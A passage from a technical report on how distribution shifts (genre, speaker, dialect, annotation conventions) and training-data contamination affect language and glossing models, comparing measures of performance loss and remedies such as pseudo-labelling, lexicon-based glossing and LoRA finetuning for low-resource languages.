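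The card's answer also makes more sense in practice, because readers should be able to tell from the source how much control the researchers had. Ginn and Palmer could choose which genres to hold out, but not who told which story. The effects of genre and speaker are therefore as hard to separate as they would be between two independent corpora.

### Domain or robustness?

GenBench defines "domain" loosely, and other researchers use the term differently. In the GlossLM results, Ginn and colleagues list Arapaho, Tsez and Uspanteko as "in-domain" and Gitksan, Lezgi, Natugu and Nyangbo as "out-of-domain". The two groups contain different languages, so this would count as a cross-lingual test in the GenBench taxonomy.

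The boundary between domain and robustness is also unclear. Hupkes and colleagues use African American English as an example of a domain, but their discussion of robustness covers groups under-represented in the training data. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the group is absent from the training data or only rare in it. By that rule, a test on African American English would be cross-domain for a model trained only on the *Wall Street Journal*, assuming the newspaper contains none. For a model trained on web text, which contains a little, the same test would measure robustness. But there is no obvious point at which "rare" becomes "absent", and outsiders often can't find out how much of a group's language the training data contains.

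GenBench's website makes the overlap larger by defining robustness as how well models handle "different input distributions representing the same task". Every covariate shift fits this definition, including a new genre or speaker.

Documentation projects do not fit well under robustness, even though Hupkes and colleagues associate it with differences in how people collected the data. A robust model in their sense ignores accidental patterns, and this would not help it with a new set of labels.

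Formally, cross-task may be the most accurate label, since the second team has changed p(y|x), which defines the task. Yet few linguists would say that switching abbreviations gave them a new task, and the taxonomy has no category for the same task under different conventions. Hupkes and colleagues expected that later research might require new categories, and this would be a useful one.

### When does a dialect become another language?

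Blaschke and colleagues trained models on labelled Standard German and tested them on Bavarian. This is the usual design of a cross-lingual test, except that people generally call Bavarian a dialect. Similarly, testing a Hindi speech recogniser on Bhojpuri could be cross-domain or cross-lingual, depending on whether Bhojpuri counts as a dialect of Hindi or a separate language, although the recordings and errors would be the same either way.

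The choice may also affect the shift type. Hupkes and colleagues include tests on different languages among their examples of full shift, but on their sample card they classify one experiment's shift from one language to another as covariate. Readers would learn more from a measure of distance, such as the perplexity ratios for Vietnamese dialects, than from either term.

Dialect tests also differ in the source of their shift. The Arabic recordings in Almieyar are natural, but Multi-VALUE's rules and VialectBench's translators turned standard text into dialect, so their shifts are generated. GenBench still counts a corpus as natural if researchers removed noisy examples for reasons unrelated to the generalisation being tested.

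### Classifiers and language models

The same change of dialect can be a covariate shift for one model and a full shift for another. Suppose a shop uses a classifier to sort messages into complaints and questions. "There's a wee problem with my order" would be a complaint in either Glasgow or London, although few Londoners would write it. Only p(x) differs between the two cities, so the change is a covariate shift for this classifier.

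For a language model, the input is the text so far and the output is the next word. Suppose that after "There's a", the next word is "little" 10% of the time in London and 3% in Glasgow, and "wee" 0% of the time in London and 8% in Glasgow. The same input has different output probabilities in the two cities, so p(y|x) has changed. Inputs that contain "wee" are also more common in Glasgow, so p(x) has changed too, which makes this a full shift.

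The reason is general. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_n) = p(w₁) × p(w₂|w₁) × … × p(w_n|w₁, …, w_{n−1})

If these conditional probabilities were all the same in both dialects, every text would be equally likely in both. So if any text is more likely in one dialect than in the other, at least one of the conditional probabilities must differ. This is why Hupkes and colleagues say that in language modelling, changes in p(x) translate directly into changes in p(y|x).

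A long input can reduce the change in p(y|x). After a page of Glaswegian, "wee" is a likely word whichever collection the page came from, because the page identifies the dialect. Most of the remaining shift is in how often such pages occur. The task can still be hard for a model that has read very little Glaswegian.

### Which conventions are in the input?

A new project is a pure label shift only if the second team annotates the same texts with the same spelling. Even then, whether it is one depends on the model's input and output. PolyGloss divides words and translates stems, while Ginn and Palmer's model does neither. The next table shows which probabilities change for each model when two projects differ in one respect.

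| Difference between projects | 2023 Uspanteko model | PolyGloss |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, such as *kamui* or *kamuy* | p(x) | p(x) |
| Division into morphemes, such as *leave-s* or *leaf-s* | p(x) | p(y\|x) |
| Grammatical labels, such as E1S or 1sgA | p(y\|x) | p(y\|x) |
| Language of the stem translations | neither | p(y\|x), unless the input indicates the language |

The last entry has an exception because PolyGloss's prompts usually include a translation of the sentence and name its language. In the example that Ginn and colleagues print, the translation and the stem glosses are both in English. If the translation and glosses were always in the same language, a switch from Spanish to English glosses would come with a change in the input, and the label shift would become a covariate shift. But nothing in the prompt indicates whether the project writes E1S or 1sgA.

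Two projects usually also record different texts, so p(x) and p(y|x) both change. "Full shift" is the correct label for this case, but it doesn't show which of the differences in the table are present.

### Do the categories describe the study or the world?

Hupkes and colleagues record a change of domain as a covariate shift by default, even though it may also change some labels. They aimed for useful distinctions rather than true but unknown ones. Researchers usually can't measure the true difference between two natural distributions, and training and test data arguably always differ to some extent. If every study got the same label for that reason, the labels would be useless for comparing studies.

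The GenBench team applies the same principle to pretraining. In its FAQ, the team writes that there is probably always a covariate shift between pretraining and finetuning, but it records one only if the researchers made the data differ on purpose. It also ignores the special symbols that hide words during pretraining, although these never occur in finetuning. By that rule, Ginn and Palmer's hidden morphemes don't count as a covariate shift either.

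This is a good defence of the taxonomy as a way to sort studies. A card marked "covariate" records what the researchers set out to test. But the definition is a mathematical statement about the data, and readers may take it literally. Wisniewski and Yvon's French taggers had one task and a new corpus, so by default their test would count as covariate shift. Yet differences in annotation seem to have caused at least half of the loss. The convention is probably also part of the reason covariate shift dominates the GenBench review. A card could show whether the researchers had checked that p(y|x) stayed the same or had only followed the default.

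### When nobody knows what the model has read

Tests of commercial models usually involve an assumed shift, because outsiders can't check whether the test material is new to the model. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Some of the tasks are meant to measure generalisation, but the training data of the models in the study was not public. The developers of the language models GPT-3 and PaLM had access to the training data but published no extensive analysis of how it related to their tests.

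Chen and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Terra also involves an assumed shift, because they knew exactly how the rewritten requests differed from the originals but not how either set differed from the model's training data. Their results still show that the model does worse on some of the rewritten requests, but not whether this is because its training data contained too few requests like them.

Ginn and colleagues left closed models out of their comparison with PolyGloss partly because much of the test data is online, so a closed model might have trained on it, which researchers call *contamination*. They concede that the same may be true of some of the models they did include, whose parameters are public. Contamination would normally have improved those models' scores, but their morpheme error rates on Uspanteko were still 0.476 to 0.730, compared with 0.160 for PolyGloss, so it hardly matters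 in this case.

### Contamination can hide a loss or create one

Suppose a model correctly answers 75% of questions about texts in familiar genres and 60% about texts in a new genre. If a share c of the new questions was in its training data, and it gets a share A_seen of those right, its measured accuracy is

A = (1 − c) × A_new + c × A_seen

With c = 0.4 and A_seen = 95%, this gives 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 95% = 74%. The model seems to lose 1 point on the new genre when it really loses 15.

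Contamination of the familiar test set has the opposite effect. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions in both the standard language and a dialect, but scores 74% on the standard test because 40% of its questions, which have been online for years, were in the training data. If researchers rewrite the questions in dialect and the model no longer recognises them, its score falls to 60%. Any rewording that prevented recognition would cause the same 14-point drop, but here it could be mistaken for an effect of dialect.

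This could be a problem for tests such as VALUE, which rewrites the much older GLUE questions. A second rewording in standard English would be a good control, because it would also no longer match the training data.

### Ways to check

The most direct check is to search the training data, when developers publish it. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, uses a version of this method. It measured how much the training data of open models overlapped in meaning with a set of unusual examples from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. At 95% confidence, at least 90% of the open models had an overlap of no more than 5%. *OODBench* then uses this result to support an argument about closed models, but this step is much weaker because their developers may have used other data.

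Searching for exact sentences would be easy for a language such as Uspanteko, but it could miss a text that another project had published in a different spelling. Finding no copies also doesn't mean the kind of text is new. A model's training data may include thousands of pages of Egyptian Arabic without including a particular Egyptian folk tale.

Data newer than the model has the same limit. Almieyar's new recordings rule out contamination, but the recognisers may have trained on plenty of other speech in the same dialects. New texts can also repeat old ones, as when a storyteller records a tale that an earlier project published. If the new texts differ from the old in genre as well as date, some of the loss may be due to the date.

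Likelihood tests are used to identify texts that are suspiciously easy for a model to predict. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 12 on a storyteller's published tales and 30 on tales she recorded last month. The model may have been trained on the published tales, but they may also be simpler or more repetitive, so the two sets need to be as similar as possible. Researchers also need the model's word probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

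Researchers can also train a small model on data chosen to exclude something. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this because true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for very large models. The researchers trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and tested it on stories with typing errors. They changed some of the words by one error each, without altering the length, and had the model read individual characters so that an error couldn't change how it divided up a word. They assumed that the original stories contained no typing errors, which a spell-checker could test.

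Researchers who work on very small languages often have this control without trying. Ginn and Palmer trained their own model, so they knew that its training data contained no anecdotes from the corpus. In this respect, their result is easier to interpret than one from a much better model whose training data is secret.

Hupkes and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from psychology, because psychologists also can't control what people have heard before an experiment. One method is to ask for the plural of a made-up word such as "wug", which a first-time participant has almost certainly never formed. A language model may well have read about "wug", so researchers would need to make up new words for each test. *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation* applies a similar idea to a whole language by using artificial dialects.

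### Does "out-of-distribution" still have a clear meaning?

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution has become blurry because language models train on such broad web text. It describes the traditional goal of detection methods as finding test examples that were not in the training data. This is a looser criterion than a difference between distributions, since even in a random split the test sentences are usually absent from the training set.

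*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, still applies the term "out-of-distribution" to large language models. It argues that they can still do worse when the language, domain or task changes, and that performance may drop abruptly with another language or highly specialised jargon. It cites the WILDS benchmark, where models did substantially worse outside the domains they had trained on. But WILDS supplies the training data along with the test data, so it shows that the term is useful when the training set is known. Someone prompting a commercial model doesn't know the training set.

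The disagreement is partly about which distribution people mean. A religious text can be out-of-distribution for the Arabic sentences used in finetuning but in-distribution for the model's pretraining data. The claim that a text is out-of-distribution is clear if researchers name the data set they are comparing it with. If that data set is secret, the claim is a hypothesis, and a model's low score on the text is weak evidence for it because the text may be difficult for other reasons.

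*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that distribution shift involves more than a change in the inputs. It defines the distribution of a language-model test to include the prompts, their format, the scoring rules and the judges. A model can look robust because a test resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when users' goals or ways of interacting with it differ from those in the test.

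Documentation projects already have this problem on a small scale. The same gloss of *xqil* can score 100% against one team's answers and 0% against another's. Conversations add another difficulty, because the model's replies affect what the user writes next. If an assistant misunderstands a Bavarian speaker's first request, she may switch to Standard German, leaving no dialect in the rest of the conversation to test it on.

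## Which of the four shifts costs a model the most?

The answer depends partly on how researchers express a loss. Ginn and Palmer's glossing model had an accuracy of 84.5% on familiar genres and 74.6% on new ones. That loss amounts to:

- 84.5 − 74.6 = 9.9 percentage points
- 9.9 / 84.5 ≈ 12% of the original accuracy
- 9.9 / 15.5 ≈ 64% more errors, since the model mislabelled 15.5% of morphemes in the familiar genres

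As in the dialect tests, the choice of measure can change which of two losses looks larger. Percentage points are probably the best measure for a linguist who corrects every mistake, because they give the number of extra corrections per hundred labels.

A net loss also leaves out the answers that improved. Tran and colleagues counted *harmful flips*, questions that a model answered correctly in standard Vietnamese but incorrectly in dialect. In the four central dialect groups, 6.54% of answers flipped this way, but the average score fell by only 3.9 points, so the dialect wording probably turned some wrong answers into right ones. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the scores included partial credit on one task and the flip counts didn't.

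### Compared with what?

A loss also depends on the score it starts from. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, distinguish two starting points. The *source drop* compares a model's score on new material with its own score on familiar material. The *target drop* compares it with the score of a model that trained on the new material. Using A(S, T) again for the score on T of a model that trained on S:

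source drop = A(S, S) − A(S, T)

target drop = A(T, T) − A(S, T)

source drop − target drop = A(S, S) − A(T, T)

The last line is the difference in difficulty. The 9.9-point loss on the new Uspanteko genres is a source drop, and the target drop is unknown.

The English treebanks EWT and GUM have all the scores needed for both calculations. With the newer annotation, the EWT parser scored 90.90 on EWT and the GUM parser scored 89.48 on GUM, so GUM seems slightly harder.

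| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | GUM | 84.74 | 6.16 | 4.74 |
| GUM | EWT | 84.27 | 5.21 | 6.63 |

Moving from EWT to GUM is worse when measured by source drop, while moving from GUM to EWT is worse when measured by target drop. The average drop across the two directions is 5.7 points on both measures, because each treebank is the source once and the target once, so their difference in difficulty cancels out.

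The source drop overstates the damage from a shift when the target domain is harder than the source domain. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on another, a source drop of 15 points. But a model trained on the other domain scores only 70 there, so the target drop is −5 points, which means the first model transferred very well to difficult material.

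The target drop can mislead in the opposite way. In the same example, a reader who saw only the −5 might think there was no problem, although users in the new domain would still get much worse results than those in the old one. A low A(T, T) can also mean that the target had too little training data, not that it was difficult.

Calderon and colleagues measured source and target drops for 21 models on seven tasks, with five or six domains per task and over 14,000 shifts. Differences in difficulty explained 71% to 99% of the variation in source drops for models that learned from examples in a prompt, and 27% to 96% for finetuned models. Some of this is expected because the source drop includes the difference in difficulty, but the share would have been much lower if target drops had varied more than difficulty did.

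The loss in a new domain also varied greatly by task. A finetuned RoBERTa-Large lost an average of 0.3 points on answering questions about Wikipedia articles but 23.9 points on aspect-based sentiment analysis, the task of finding the features a review mentions and judging the writer's opinion of each. The sentiment data came from several earlier collections, so differences in annotation may have added to that loss.

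On a smaller set of domains for the same sentiment task, the best finetuned model's score fell from 74.4 to 47.2 when it was tested on new domains. GPT-4, a 2023 model given only four examples in its prompt, fell from 51.0 to 47.9 when those examples came from another domain. GPT-4's score fell far less, but the two models scored about the same on new domains.

### A ceiling that can be too high

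Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, also compare models with ones that trained on the target. They study reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Developers may want to use such models on tasks that people can't check, so Clymer and colleagues built 69 shifts on tasks that people can check, such as from easy puzzles to hard ones. They call their measure *elicitation*:

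elicitation = accuracy after training on the source / accuracy after training on the target

If a model gets 72% of hard puzzles right after training on easy ones and 90% after training on hard ones, its elicitation is 72/90, or 0.8. But guessing between two responses gives 50%, so a model that learned nothing useful would still have an elicitation of 50/90, or 0.56.

The comparison model can also set too high a standard. Training it on target data may teach it new skills, when the aim is to find out what the original model could already do. To limit this, Clymer and colleagues used at most 650 target examples. The target data may also contain shortcuts. In their tests for flattery, certain prompts always went with the correct answer, so they removed those prompts from the comparison model's training data.

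A random split of the Uspanteko anecdotes would cause a similar problem, because it would overestimate A(T, T), and therefore the target drop, for new anecdotes. Holding out whole texts would avoid most of this overestimate.

### The four shifts side by side

The next table converts results for all four shifts into error rates. The Hungarian and French figures are averages over every pair of corpora.

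| Shift | Task and model | What the rate counts | Familiar | New | Points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Uspanteko glossing, small neural model | morphemes | 15.5% | 25.4% | 9.9 | 64% |
| Speaker | Ainu speech recognition | words | about 20% | about 40% | about 20 | about 100% |
| Speaker | Iban speech recognition, small neural model | words | 14.4% | 16.9% | 2.6 | 18% |
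| Speaker | 13 African languages, Gemma 3n | words | 41.5% | 44.7% | 3.2 | 8% |
| Dialect | Bavarian requests, finetuned text models | requests | 6.9% | 40.3% | 33.4 | 484% |
| Dialect | Indian English questions about email, GPT-5.6 Terra | questions | 7.2% | 11.1% | 3.9 | 54% |
| Dialect | Vietnamese, ten models, four tasks | 100 minus the score | 37.8% | 40.6% | 2.8 | 7% |
| Project | Hungarian part-of-speech tagging, three corpora | words | 1.6% | 6.2% | 4.6 | 281% |
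| Project | French part-of-speech tagging, four treebanks | words | 4.1% | 7.9% | 3.8 | 93% |

These results don't support a ranking of the four shifts. Dialect shifts produced both the largest and the smallest increases in errors. The order also depends on the measure, since the Hungarian taggers lost fewer points than the Uspanteko model but had a much larger increase in errors.

Comparing the two error rates within a row is reasonable, but attributing the difference between two rows to the shift alone is not, because the task, the model and the definition of an error also change between them.

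Some comparisons within a row also isolate the shift better than others. The Vietnamese and Indian English tests used the same questions in both varieties, so a change of topic can't explain the loss. Both kinds of Iban test used recordings of the same people. The French and Hungarian averages cancel out differences in difficulty between the corpora but still include differences in genre. The Uspanteko loss could be partly due to harder texts and new speakers.

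Rice and colleagues' scores for GlossLM on Arapaho and Kotiria can't go in the table, because neither language has a second score under another project's conventions.

Some of the studies allow fair comparisons within their own results. For example, the six Vietnamese dialect groups are comparable because the same ten models answered the same 400 items in each.

### Does the order of shift types predict the loss?

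The loss was 33.4 points on the Bavarian test, which counts as a covariate shift, but only about 4 points between annotation projects in French or Hungarian, even though a new project usually causes a full shift. The GenBench taxonomy, by contrast, describes covariate shift as the easiest type to handle and full shift as the most extreme.

The order makes more sense as a guide to what a model would need to avoid the loss. It would need to learn the task better to handle covariate shift, but would need information about the new names when a new project renames its labels.

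The size of the loss from renaming depends on how many labels change. Suppose a model has accuracy a, and a new project renames labels that account for a share s of the correct answers. If the model was equally accurate on the renamed labels and the others, its new accuracy is

a × (1 − s)

If the second project renamed labels that cover 1% of the morphemes, the Uspanteko model's accuracy would fall from 84.5% to 83.7%. If the renamed labels covered half the morphemes, accuracy would fall to about 42%. Renaming labels that cover about 12% of the morphemes, which a few common prefixes could account for, would lower accuracy as much as the new genres did.

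### How bad is an unseen language?

Testing a model on an unseen language gives a sense of how large the loss can be, since nearly all the words and much of the grammar are new to it. Ginn and colleagues' PolyGloss paper reports error rates for their earlier model, GlossLM, on nine languages and marks those absent from its training data with asterisks.

The table's caption lists Arapaho, Tsez and Gitksan as the languages in the training data, but the asterisks are inconsistent with this, because Gitksan has one and Uspanteko doesn't. The GlossLM paper shows that the asterisks are right, since Ginn and colleagues trained the model on 9,774 Uspanteko examples and left out Gitksan. The paper doesn't establish whether the training data included Ainu and Ruuli, which became test languages only with PolyGloss, so the averages below exclude them.

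GlossLM's average morpheme error rate was 0.14 on the three languages it had trained on and 0.92 on the four it had not. The GlossLM paper reports a fall in accuracy from 78.0% to 2.4%. This loss of about 76 points is far larger than the 9.9-point loss for new genres, although GlossLM was also doing a harder task, glossing words that had not been divided into morphemes. The unseen languages also came from other projects with their own labels, so the language was not the only change.

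The PolyGloss paper also gives error rates for models that Ginn and colleagues trained on each language separately. Comparing these rates with GlossLM's gives a target drop.

| Language | Training examples | GlossLM, language unseen | Model trained on the language | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 89 | 0.870 | 0.841 | 0.029 |
| Lezgi | 646 | 0.940 | 0.382 | 0.558 |
| Natugu | 786 | 0.893 | 0.144 | 0.749 |
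| Nyangbo | 1,221 | 0.990 | 0.225 | 0.765 |

GlossLM glossed Gitksan very badly, and the target drop is small only because 89 examples weren't enough to train a good model for comparison. PolyGloss, which trained on those examples along with many other languages, had an error rate of 0.597. With PolyGloss as the comparison, the target drop rises to 0.273. A small target drop for a language with little data may therefore mean only that nobody has trained a good model for it yet.

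### Can anyone predict the loss?

Perplexity could help a linguist predict how bad a model's glosses will be before correcting any, since it correlates strongly with PolyGloss's error rates across languages (r² = 0.951).

The Vietnamese results look even better at first. Across the six dialect groups, the perplexity ratios and average losses in Tran and colleagues' paper give an r² of 0.99. But across their four tasks, the same calculation gives only 0.10:

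| Task | Perplexity ratio, dialect to standard | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 1.44 | 2.55 |
| Recognising emotions | 2.12 | 2.08 |
| Inference | 2.24 | 1.45 |
| Questions about a passage | 2.39 | 5.21 |

Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, not how much the task depends on that wording. Both r² values are also rough, since there are only six groups and four tasks. Tran and colleagues measured perplexity with only one small model and warn that another might rank the dialects differently.

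Across studies, a larger rise in perplexity also doesn't reliably mean a larger rise in errors. On the new Uspanteko genres, perplexity was 21% higher and errors rose by 64%. In the hardest Vietnamese group, perplexity more than tripled, but errors rose by only about 16%.

Changed labels are a more basic problem because they don't affect perplexity on the transcription. Researchers could instead calculate perplexity on the correct glosses. If the model gives one team's E1S a probability of 0.9 and a second team's 1sgA a probability of 0.001, the perplexity for that label is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, when scored against the first team's gloss and 1/0.001, or 1,000, against the second team's. The higher perplexity would reveal the change, but calculating it requires glosses from the second team, and anyone who has those can measure the error rate directly.

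Ginn and colleagues don't specify which kind of perplexity they used. If it was perplexity on the glosses, the close correlation is less surprising, because a model that gives the correct labels a low probability will usually get them wrong. That measure would also be less useful for a language that has no glosses.

Calderon and colleagues tried a simpler predictor, the difference in word frequencies between two domains. For finetuned models, its correlation with the target drop was 0.73 in sentiment analysis but only 0.02 in question answering. For models that learned from a prompt, the correlation was never above 0.26. A model's score on a new domain was usually much more closely related to the score of a model trained on that domain than to its own score on its original domain. The difficulty of the new domain therefore seems to matter more than how well the model did on the original one.

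The most reliable method may be to gloss a small sample by hand. If a model labels 75% of 300 morphemes correctly, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 300) = 0.025

or 2.5 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 70% and 80%. This assumes that errors are independent. Errors in one text tend to resemble each other, so the sample should come from several texts and speakers, and the real uncertainty will still be somewhat larger. Unlike perplexity, a sample glossed in the linguist's own conventions would also show the cost of unfamiliar labels.

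### How to separate the shifts

To find out which shift lowers performance the most, researchers would need to change each one separately for the same model and task. The Manx speech tests don't quite do this, because speaker and genre changed together.

The English treebanks come closer to isolating the effect of annotation. In Zeldes and Schneider's tests, parsers lost an average of 6.2 points on the other team's treebank with the older annotation and 5.7 with the newer, more consistent one. The annotation changes therefore removed about 9% of the loss.

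A *crossed design* tests every combination of the changes. Suppose researchers train a glossing model on stories by some Uspanteko speakers and then test it on four sets of new texts, with these invented accuracies:

| | Speakers in the training data | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 82% | 79% |
| Anecdotes | 77% | 70% |

Performance drops by 5 points on the new genre when the speakers are familiar and by 9 when they are new. A new speaker lowers it by 3 points in stories and 7 in anecdotes. Changing both lowers it by 12 points, 4 more than the sum of the separate drops for genre (5) and speaker (3). Statisticians call these extra 4 points an *interaction*. They might arise if people's styles differ more when they talk about their own lives than when they retell traditional stories.

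Ginn and Palmer's experiment corresponds roughly to the 82% and the 70%, and those two figures alone can't separate the three effects.

The researchers could cancel out any difference in difficulty by training a second model on the same number of anecdotes, repeating the tests and averaging the losses in both directions, as with the treebanks.

Adding a documentation project to the design would require a second set of glosses for the test texts, but no new recordings. Dialect is harder to add, because most people speak only one dialect of a language natively. The design would need several speakers of each dialect, or people fluent in two.

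Two options for each of the four shifts give 16 combinations. Testing them all would require eight sets of texts, each with two sets of glosses. At five texts per set, that would be 40 texts, compared with the 27 that Ginn and Palmer used. A full experiment would therefore be more realistic for a larger language such as German or Arabic, although the losses there might be different.

For Uspanteko, the second set of glosses would be the easiest part to do. Glossing even a few of the existing test texts a second time would be enough for a first comparison, using the same model and sentences, of how much performance drops with a new genre and how much it drops with another project's labels.

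## What reduces the loss under each shift?

A remedy has to supply what the model lacks, which may be better training for unfamiliar sentences, new vocabulary or another team's labels.

### Three methods for a new genre

Ginn and Palmer tried to make their Uspanteko model better at anecdotes and advice without training it on any human glosses from those genres.

They started with *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. For a parameter w, the update is

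w_new = w − η(g + λw)

where g is the adjustment that the training examples call for, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and λ is the weight decay. A parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it away from zero, so the model should rely less on patterns that occurred once or twice. With an invented learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.75, a parameter that no example affected would shrink by about 7% over 1,000 steps.

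The usual recommendation for weight decay is a λ of 0 or 0.01. Ginn and Palmer tried six values, and 0.75 gave the best accuracy on the new genres, 75.1% compared with 74.6% for no decay. A λ of 0.01 should change very little, yet accuracy with it was only 73.7%. Training runs may therefore easily differ by half a point by chance, and the gain from 0.75 may be partly luck.

Their next method relabels unknown morphemes using a second network, the *denoiser*, trained only on gloss lines to learn which labels tend to occur together. Suppose *ya'* ("give") had never occurred in training and the first model labelled it a noun. The denoiser receives the labels for the whole sentence and predicts which label belongs in that position. A stem that follows a tense marker and a person marker is often a verb, so the denoiser might predict VT (transitive verb), which would replace the noun label. Labels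 of known morphemes stay the same.

This raised accuracy from 75.1% to 75.3%, a net gain of 30 to 40 morphemes, although the first model had mislabelled 854 unknown ones. The gain was small partly because Uspanteko stems that are not verbs can also serve as predicates and take some of the same affixes as verbs, so the labels around an unknown stem don't always reveal its word class.

The last method, *iterative pseudo-labelling*, turns the model's own predictions into training data:

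1. The model labels 2,128 sentences from the new genres.
2. For each sentence, the researchers average the probabilities that the model gave to its chosen labels. This is the model's confidence.
3. They keep the most confident quarter, about 532 sentences, and treat the predicted labels as correct.
4. They train the model further on these sentences together with the original 5,049.
5. They repeat the process with the new model.

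Ginn and Palmer stopped after two rounds because a third slightly lowered accuracy. Keeping half of the predictions instead of a quarter also worked less well, presumably because more of them were wrong.

In this table, each row adds a method to those above it.

| Model | Familiar genres | New genres, development set | New genres, final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
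| Heavier weight decay | 84.6% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| Denoiser | 84.7% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 86.5% | 76.9% | 77.5% |

On the final test, the three methods together removed 8.2% of the errors, and pseudo-labelling contributed more than half of the gain.

### Why the gains were small

The methods only narrowed the gap between familiar and new genres from 9.9 points to 9.6 on the development set. Pseudo-labelling was meant to adapt the model to the new genres, but it raised accuracy by similar amounts on stories and histories (1.8 points) and on anecdotes and advice (1.6 points). Some of its benefit may therefore come from the extra training on the original sentences. Training for equally long without the pseudo-labels would have helped test this.

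None of the three methods supplies new facts about Uspanteko. The denoiser can correct only unknown morphemes, which caused about a third of the gap. Pseudo-labelling selects sentences that the model already labels with high confidence, so it probably leaves out many sentences with difficult morphemes. It also adds any high-confidence mistakes to the training data.

Ginn and Palmer attribute the small gains to ambiguity, unseen morphemes and labels that never occurred in training. They also suggest that pseudo-labelling helped little because the new texts were too similar to the old ones, and that it might help more with texts that differ more. That is possible, but the model's pseudo-labels for such texts would also contain more errors.

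A linguist just starting on a new genre might gain even less. Ginn and Palmer chose the weight decay, the share of predictions and the number of rounds by checking accuracy on glossed anecdotes and advice, and she would not yet have glossed texts in her genre to check against.

### New words and a lexicon that users can extend

*CWoMP* (Alper, Rice and colleagues, 2026) presents a glossing model that chooses morphemes from a lexicon instead of writing glosses letter by letter. Each entry pairs a morpheme with its gloss, such as *-tq* with PL.

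An encoder turns each word, together with its sentence and usually a translation, into a vector (a list of numbers). It does the same for each lexicon entry. Training moves each word's vector closer to those of the morphemes it contains and away from the others. A second, smaller network then analyses a word by choosing lexicon entries one at a time until it chooses an end marker.

To add a morpheme, a user enters its form and gloss, and the encoder computes a vector for it. The model can choose the new entry immediately, and none of its parameters change.

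Alper and colleagues compared CWoMP with PolyGloss on the same data. The table gives morpheme error rates.

| Language | PolyGloss | CWoMP, lexicon from training | CWoMP, extended lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arapaho | 0.152 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| Uspanteko | 0.160 | 0.215 | 0.177 |
| Tsez | 0.072 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Gitksan | 0.597 | 0.670 | 0.523 |
| Lezgi | 0.357 | 0.345 | 0.259 |
| Natugu | 0.142 | 0.161 | 0.126 |
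| Nyangbo | 0.222 | 0.220 | 0.186 |
| Average | 0.243 | 0.263 | 0.207 |

The last column isn't a fair comparison with PolyGloss, because Alper and colleagues extended the lexicon with every morpheme from the test sentences and its correct gloss. The model still had to choose the right entry for each word, but no linguist would know in advance which entries to add. The researchers call the result an upper bound. With only the training lexicon, CWoMP had a lower error rate than PolyGloss in three of the seven languages and a slightly higher one on average. This is still a good result, because each CWoMP model learned from the glosses of a single language.

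In real use, a linguist would add a morpheme after the model had got it wrong. If the morpheme occurs five times in her texts, the new entry can help with the other four, but it can't help if the morpheme occurs only once. The benefit therefore depends on how often new morphemes recur, which Alper and colleagues did not measure.

The fixed list also makes CWoMP sensitive to spelling. In the Uspanteko data, the word for "grandmother" is *tiit'* in the training set and *tit'* in the test set, and the model can't output a form that is missing from its lexicon. A new project with its own spelling could cause many such errors. GlossLM can write any gloss, and it correctly glossed a Gitksan word as "police", a gloss that never occurred in the Gitksan training data. For the same reason, it can also produce labels that don't exist, such as PST.UW where the Tsez annotators write PST.UNW.

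*GlossAssist* describes an annotation program that adds each gloss a linguist accepts to CWoMP's lexicon. Its developers have yet to test how much time this saves. They warn that a tired linguist may accept a plausible but wrong suggestion, which would add the mistake to the lexicon, and the model could choose it again in later sentences.

### New labels

If a second project has only renamed the labels, the simplest remedy is a conversion table, which requires no machine learning. A linguist could write one for the Uspanteko model's 68 labels, turning E1S into 1sgA and so on, and a program could apply it to every output. This also works if the new project merges two labels into one. It fails if the project splits a label, for instance a past-tense label into one for events the speaker witnessed and one for events they didn't, because the old label doesn't determine which new label is correct.

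Ginn and Palmer suggest that pseudo-labelling could help when the new texts follow other labelling conventions. That seems unlikely when labels have been renamed, because the model predicts only labels it has already learned. Repeating the process would not make it produce a new label such as 1sgA.

Ginn and colleagues propose finetuning PolyGloss on a small number of the linguist's own glossed sentences. Changing all 580 million parameters would be too technical and expensive for most linguists, so they use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. A neural network stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

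W_new = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 8, which Ginn and colleagues used, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This limits the changes the model can learn, but training takes less computation and often needs less data.

PolyGloss adapted quickly when trained further on Vamale, a language of New Caledonia that was absent from its glossed training data. Training started with 50 sentences and added 50 at a time, up to all 380. ByT5, the model PolyGloss is built on, never improved, so the earlier training on glosses from other languages evidently helped. The longest training run took 12 minutes on one powerful graphics processor, and the paper suggests that glossing software could retrain overnight.

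The Vamale test doesn't show how well LoRA teaches a model new labels, because both the language and the project were new. Researchers could measure how many sentences PolyGloss needs to adopt new labels by training it on a second team's glosses of Uspanteko, a language it has already learned.

### Can a linguist just explain the rules?

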